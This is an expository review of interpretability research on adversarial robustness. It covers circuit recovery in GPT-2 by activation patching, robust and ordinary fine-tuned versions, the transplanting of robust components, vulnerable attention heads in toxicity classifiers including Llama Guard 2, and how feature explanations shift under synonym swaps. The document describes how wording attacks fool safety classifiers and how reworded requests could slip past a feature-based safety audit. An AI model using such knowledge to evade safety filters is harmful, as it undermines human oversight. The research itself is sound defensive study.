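Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, recovered circuits from GPT-2 Small. This model has 144 attention heads, which move information from one word of a text to another, and 12 blocks of ordinary hidden units. Elimadi's map of the model has 32,491 connections. The task was to finish sentences like "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to", where the right answer is "Anna". The recovery goes as follows:

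1. Choose a number $Y$ that measures the behaviour. Here it is the score for "Anna" minus the score for "Tom".
2. Write a contrasting prompt with a different answer. Swapping the two names makes "Tom" correct.
3. Score each connection by how much $Y$ would change if that connection carried its activation from one prompt while the network processed the other. This kind of substitution is called activation patching.
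4. Keep the $k$ connections with the largest scores, whether positive or negative. Give them their activations from the original prompt, give all the others their activations from the contrasting prompt, and measure $Y$ again.

Patching thousands of connections one at a time is slow, so Elimadi estimated the scores from gradients. If an activation differs by 0.5 between the two prompts, and $Y$ rises by 3 for each unit of that activation, the estimated effect is 1.5. A gradient taken at one point can give a poor estimate, as it did for the one-input network whose slope suddenly changed, so the method combines gradients from five steps between the two prompts.

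Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the circuit restores:

$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{contrast})}{Y(\text{original})-Y(\text{contrast})} .$$

Suppose "Anna" leads by 4 on the original prompt and trails by 4 on the contrasting one. A circuit that restores a lead of 2.8 has a faithfulness of $(2.8+4)/8=0.85$. A lead of zero gives 0.5, so a circuit can be "50% faithful" while scoring both names equally.

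*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that scores of this kind can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because a patch can overshoot or push the network in the wrong direction. In the ordinary version of GPT-2, a circuit with only the top-ranked connection had a faithfulness of −0.97. Elimadi suggests this is probably because ranking connections by absolute size includes some that work against the right answer.

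### A robust and an ordinary version of GPT-2

Elimadi trained GPT-2 Small further in two ways, using the same billion words and word fragments in the same order. One version trained on ordinary text. For the other, half of the loss came from text that PGD attacked by shifting the vector for each word by up to 10% of the average vector's length.

When Elimadi attacked the two versions, loss rose by 1.642 nats (the unit for loss measured with natural logarithms) in the ordinary one and by 0.362 nats in the robust one. These increases typically divide the probability of the correct next word by about 5.2 and 1.4, respectively. Both versions still chose the right name on more than 99% of prompts. A sparse autoencoder identified 1,612 features active on the task in the ordinary version and 1,196 in the robust one.

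The table gives the smallest circuit, among the sizes Elimadi tried, that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version, connections | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust version, connections | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi doesn't count anything below 85% as a circuit, so the ordinary version's advantage at 70% is in fragments that don't yet do the task properly. At 95%, the robust version needs about 6% of its connections and the ordinary one about half.

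That eightfold gap depends partly on how one reads the results. The robust version's faithfulness was 97% with 2,000 connections, 92% with 4,000, and 98% with 8,000. If faithfulness had to stay above 95% as the circuit grew, the robust version would need 8,000 connections, half as many as the ordinary version. The fourfold gap at 90% would stay the same under this stricter rule.

Elimadi recovered each circuit only once, on 200 prompts, so nobody knows how much the sizes would vary with other prompts. But all four robust versions that passed a check for gradient masking needed fewer connections than the ordinary version at 90% and 95%, as did a robust version trained on a different collection of web text.

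These results don't explain why the robust version withstands attack. Both prompts used to recover the circuit are ordinary sentences, and faithfulness measures only the choice between two names. Elimadi measured robustness separately, as the rise in loss on general web text. A small circuit doesn't limit an attacker either, because an attack can act through the full network's other 30,000 or so connections. Circuit size could indicate robustness, but these experiments give no reason to think it is a cause.

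To recover a circuit for robustness itself, one could use an attacked text as the contrasting prompt if the network is fragile, because the attack then greatly changes $Y$. In a robust network, the attack changes $Y$ very little, so the denominator of the faithfulness formula is close to zero. If the lead is 4.0 without an attack and 3.8 with one, an error of 0.1 in the circuit's lead changes its faithfulness by 0.5.

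### Removing and transplanting robustness

A circuit-level explanation of robustness would have to identify components whose removal destroys the network's robustness but leaves its ordinary accuracy nearly unchanged, and which make a fragile network robust when transplanted into it. Removing the whole first layer would destroy both robustness and accuracy, so it wouldn't help explain why the network is robust.

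The threshold in the invented two-input network passes both tests, because changing it alone can make the network robust or stop it being robust, without affecting the score on the unaltered input.

Removal tests can mislead when components interact. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy circuit in which two components cancel each other. Removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves the output unchanged. In language models, another component can take over from the one removed, making the removed component look unimportant. Researchers therefore need to remove components in groups as well as individually.

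In image classifiers, the best evidence concerns groups of layers. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided several convolutional networks into six modules each, then reset some modules to random weights and retrained them while keeping the rest fixed. When they retrained the first two modules of a robust CIFAR-10 network on ordinary images, the network lost its robustness, but its accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Adversarial training of only the early modules made an ordinary network robust, but the same training of only the late modules did not.

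In a ResNet-18, the gains in robustness built up over the first seven layers, and no single layer was responsible. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the middle modules also mattered. These results nearly meet both requirements, but Siddiqui and Breuel trained new modules in place instead of moving existing ones. They found where robustness can arise in a network but not what those layers compute.

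In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) took a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, kept every layer except the last, and trained a new last layer on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The new classifier correctly classified 17.70% of attacked images, compared with 0% when the reused layers came from an ordinary network. Direct adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 45.84%, so reusing the layers transferred less than half of that robustness. The reused robust layers also lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 83.05% to 72.05%.

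*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that retraining only the last layer of robust networks on ordinary images improved ordinary accuracy but reduced robustness by even more. Shafahi and colleagues had seen no such loss when they retrained the end of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. A robust network's representation probably contains both robust and fragile combinations of features, so the outcome depends on which ones the new last layer uses.

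Some of a network's robustness may be located in parts smaller than a layer. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced a deep part of a ResNet with several parallel versions, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. After adversarial training on CIFAR-100, some single experts were more robust than the full network with its router. This happened when the router sent most images to a few experts, which then received most of the adversarial training. Because an expert is self-contained, it would be a natural candidate for a transplant.

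For language models, *Weight Patching* (2026) describes a method that would suit such a test. It copies components from a specialised model into the base model from which it was trained. The components fit because the two models share an origin, so their neurons are in the same order. Elimadi's two versions of GPT-2 also share an origin, so researchers could copy components from the robust version into the ordinary one, a few at a time, and see when the attack stops raising the loss. To decide where to start, they might adapt the score in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023), which estimates how much each module contributes to robustness.

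### Early layers in transformers

Early layers also appear to be important in transformers. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that cancelling an attack's effects in the first layer of a vision transformer was enough to restore high accuracy, while cancelling them only in the late layers left accuracy near zero.

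*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models. Its repair method patches activations from undisturbed text into runs on disturbed text. In Llama-3-8B, the repair worked best at layer 1. In Qwen2.5-14B, it corrected 73.1% of failures in the first third of the layers and 42.3% in the last third, while a control with unrelated activations corrected 20.5%. But the clearest signs that a model was about to fail appeared in late layers. Three of the five smaller models failed a check on the patching procedure, so their results are only exploratory.

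This evidence is weaker than it seems. If researchers undo a disturbance in an early layer, the rest of the network receives nearly what it would have received without the disturbance, so it should recover even if the early layer isn't to blame for the failure. These experiments also rely on researchers to repair the failure, whereas a robust network has to avoid failing without intervention.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, come closer to that by building a defence into the network. They add a small module to a language model that classifies text, and train only this module to resist attacks. Its trainable parameters amount to about 0.01% of the model's. The module works well in an early or middle layer but not in a very late one. It also has to correct the representations of several words near the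 end of the text. If it corrects only the last word's representation, attention brings the attack's effects back in from earlier words.

Here, adding a known component makes a network more robust, and removing it restores the original model. That would be a good explanation of why the modified classifier is more robust, but it doesn't show that adversarial training of a whole network builds anything similar.

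### Attention heads in toxicity classifiers

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tested components as small as single attention heads. They trained separate versions of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to label text as toxic or non-toxic using either Jigsaw, a set of comments written by people, or ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups. They also examined Llama Guard 2, a larger model built to detect unsafe text. They attacked the classifiers with small wording changes and kept the texts on which the attacks succeeded.

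Next, they set each head's output to zero in turn. A head is crucial if zeroing it raises the loss on ordinary text, and vulnerable if zeroing it lowers the loss on attacked text. The table gives the top head of each kind, with changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Classifier | Most crucial head | Lost on ordinary text | Most vulnerable head | Gained on attacked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
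| BERT, Jigsaw | layer 9, head 5 | 5.03 | layer 9, head 5 | 50.5 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | layer 6, head 1 | 11.58 | layer 6, head 1 | 70.4 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | layer 11, head 2 | 0.55 | layer 9, head 5 | 23.6 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | layer 4, head 1 | 0.54 | layer 6, head 1 | 23.5 |
| Llama Guard 2, ToxiGen | layer 13, head 18 | 4.00 | layer 1, head 29 | 37.3 |

The gains on Jigsaw are the largest, but they mostly don't reflect robustness. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments that Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked were toxic. The attack on BERT succeeded 5,026 times, so in at least 88% of those cases it made BERT label a harmless comment toxic. A classifier that labelled every comment harmless would get all of these harmless comments right.

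Silencing the vulnerable heads seems to push the classifier in that direction. Furniturewala and Zubiaga silenced RoBERTa's two most vulnerable heads and varied the share of toxic comments in the test set. When 10% of the comments were toxic, silencing the heads lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.67 points and raised accuracy on attacked text by 87.06 points. When 90% were toxic, ordinary accuracy fell by 36.88 points and accuracy on attacked text rose by only 9.90. They conclude that the heads detect toxic text. Such heads don't meet the requirement that removing them should spare ordinary accuracy, even though the loss looks small on a test set with few toxic comments.

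The two roles are more separate in the ToxiGen classifiers. At every share of toxic text tested, silencing the two most vulnerable heads lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 2.35 points and raised accuracy on attacked text by 15.5 to 38.4 points. In Llama Guard 2, the ten most crucial heads and the ten most vulnerable heads did not overlap, but Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not measure how much silencing the vulnerable heads lowers the model's ordinary accuracy.

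They also tested the altered classifiers on texts that had fooled the original ones. An attacker who targeted an altered classifier directly might find new texts that fool it, so these gains are not gains in robust accuracy. The results are also about why fragile classifiers fail. To explain a robust classifier in the same way, researchers would have to show that adversarial training had weakened a vulnerable head, then restore the head's old weights and check that the robustness disappeared.

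### Whether the explanations are too fragile

Ladner and Althoff found that a synonym can change most of GPT-2's top features, which is an objection to this whole approach. An explanation that changes whenever the input does can hardly explain why the network's answer stays the same. In their example, a sentence about growing a pathogen in a culture was reworded slightly without changing its meaning, and the dominant features then concerned workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on those features would have stopped the original request and allowed the reworded one.

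One reply is that the model's own computation changed, so a good explanation should change with it. Ladner and Althoff partly agree, since they expect stable features only from a robust model. One could test this on Elimadi's two versions of GPT-2. The robust version should keep more of its top features when someone replaces a word with a synonym.

But the reply doesn't cover all their findings. They also compared a layer's actual activations with the features' reconstruction of them on the same disturbed input, where any difference is an error in the explanation. The worst-case difference was substantial in GPT-2 and grew in later layers. Retraining a sparse autoencoder with a verifier's bounds cut the proven limit on this difference by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to stay in the top 20 under every allowed change.

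Another reply is that Ladner and Althoff tested substitutes for parts of a network, while circuits like Elimadi's consist of the network's own heads and connections. The objection therefore applies to Elimadi's feature counts but not directly to the circuit sizes.

Circuits made of a network's own parts can also be fragile. Hadad and colleagues recovered circuits from small image classifiers in the usual way, by checking on sample images that the circuit's scores stayed close to the network's. They then used the verifier α,β-CROWN to check whether the scores stayed close under every change to those images up to a small fixed size. They did for 46.5% of the circuits on CIFAR-10 and only 9.5% on TaxiNet, a set of images for guiding aircraft on the ground.

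They also let the verifier decide which components to remove, so every circuit they recovered was faithful throughout the budget. The average CIFAR-10 circuit grew only from 16.5 filters to 19.2, but recovering one took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits with a stability guarantee can be smaller than ordinary ones and more accurate under distribution shift. Fragility therefore comes from some recovery methods rather than from circuits in general.

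A test of an explanation can demand too much stability. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) considers an adversary who chooses which supposedly unused components to switch off. The adversary can choose them so that their random interference adds up and changes the output. Requiring explanations to withstand this would rule out ones that most people would accept. The paper suggests testing only the alterations that researchers might realistically want to make. For an explanation of robustness, the relevant alterations are those an attacker can cause by changing the input. If an attack within the budget can make the interference add up, the explanation has to account for it.

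*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) identified another weakness of patching, which is that it can create activations the network never reaches on real inputs. Some of the large effects of patching then come from circuits that are normally inactive. Setting a head to zero could cause the same problem. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting models that score other models' answers, flags patched activations more than two standard deviations from the usual ones.

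A verified circuit could help explain robustness. Suppose that, for every image in the budget around an original image, each of the circuit's scores stays within 0.2 of the network's and the correct label's lead in the circuit is at least 1. The correct label's score can be at most 0.2 lower in the full network than in the circuit, and a wrong label's at most 0.2 higher, so the network's lead is at least 0.6. This proves that the network is robust at the original image and that the circuit's small set of components is enough to make it so. Researchers could then transplant those components into a fragile network. So far, verifiers can support such proofs only for small networks.
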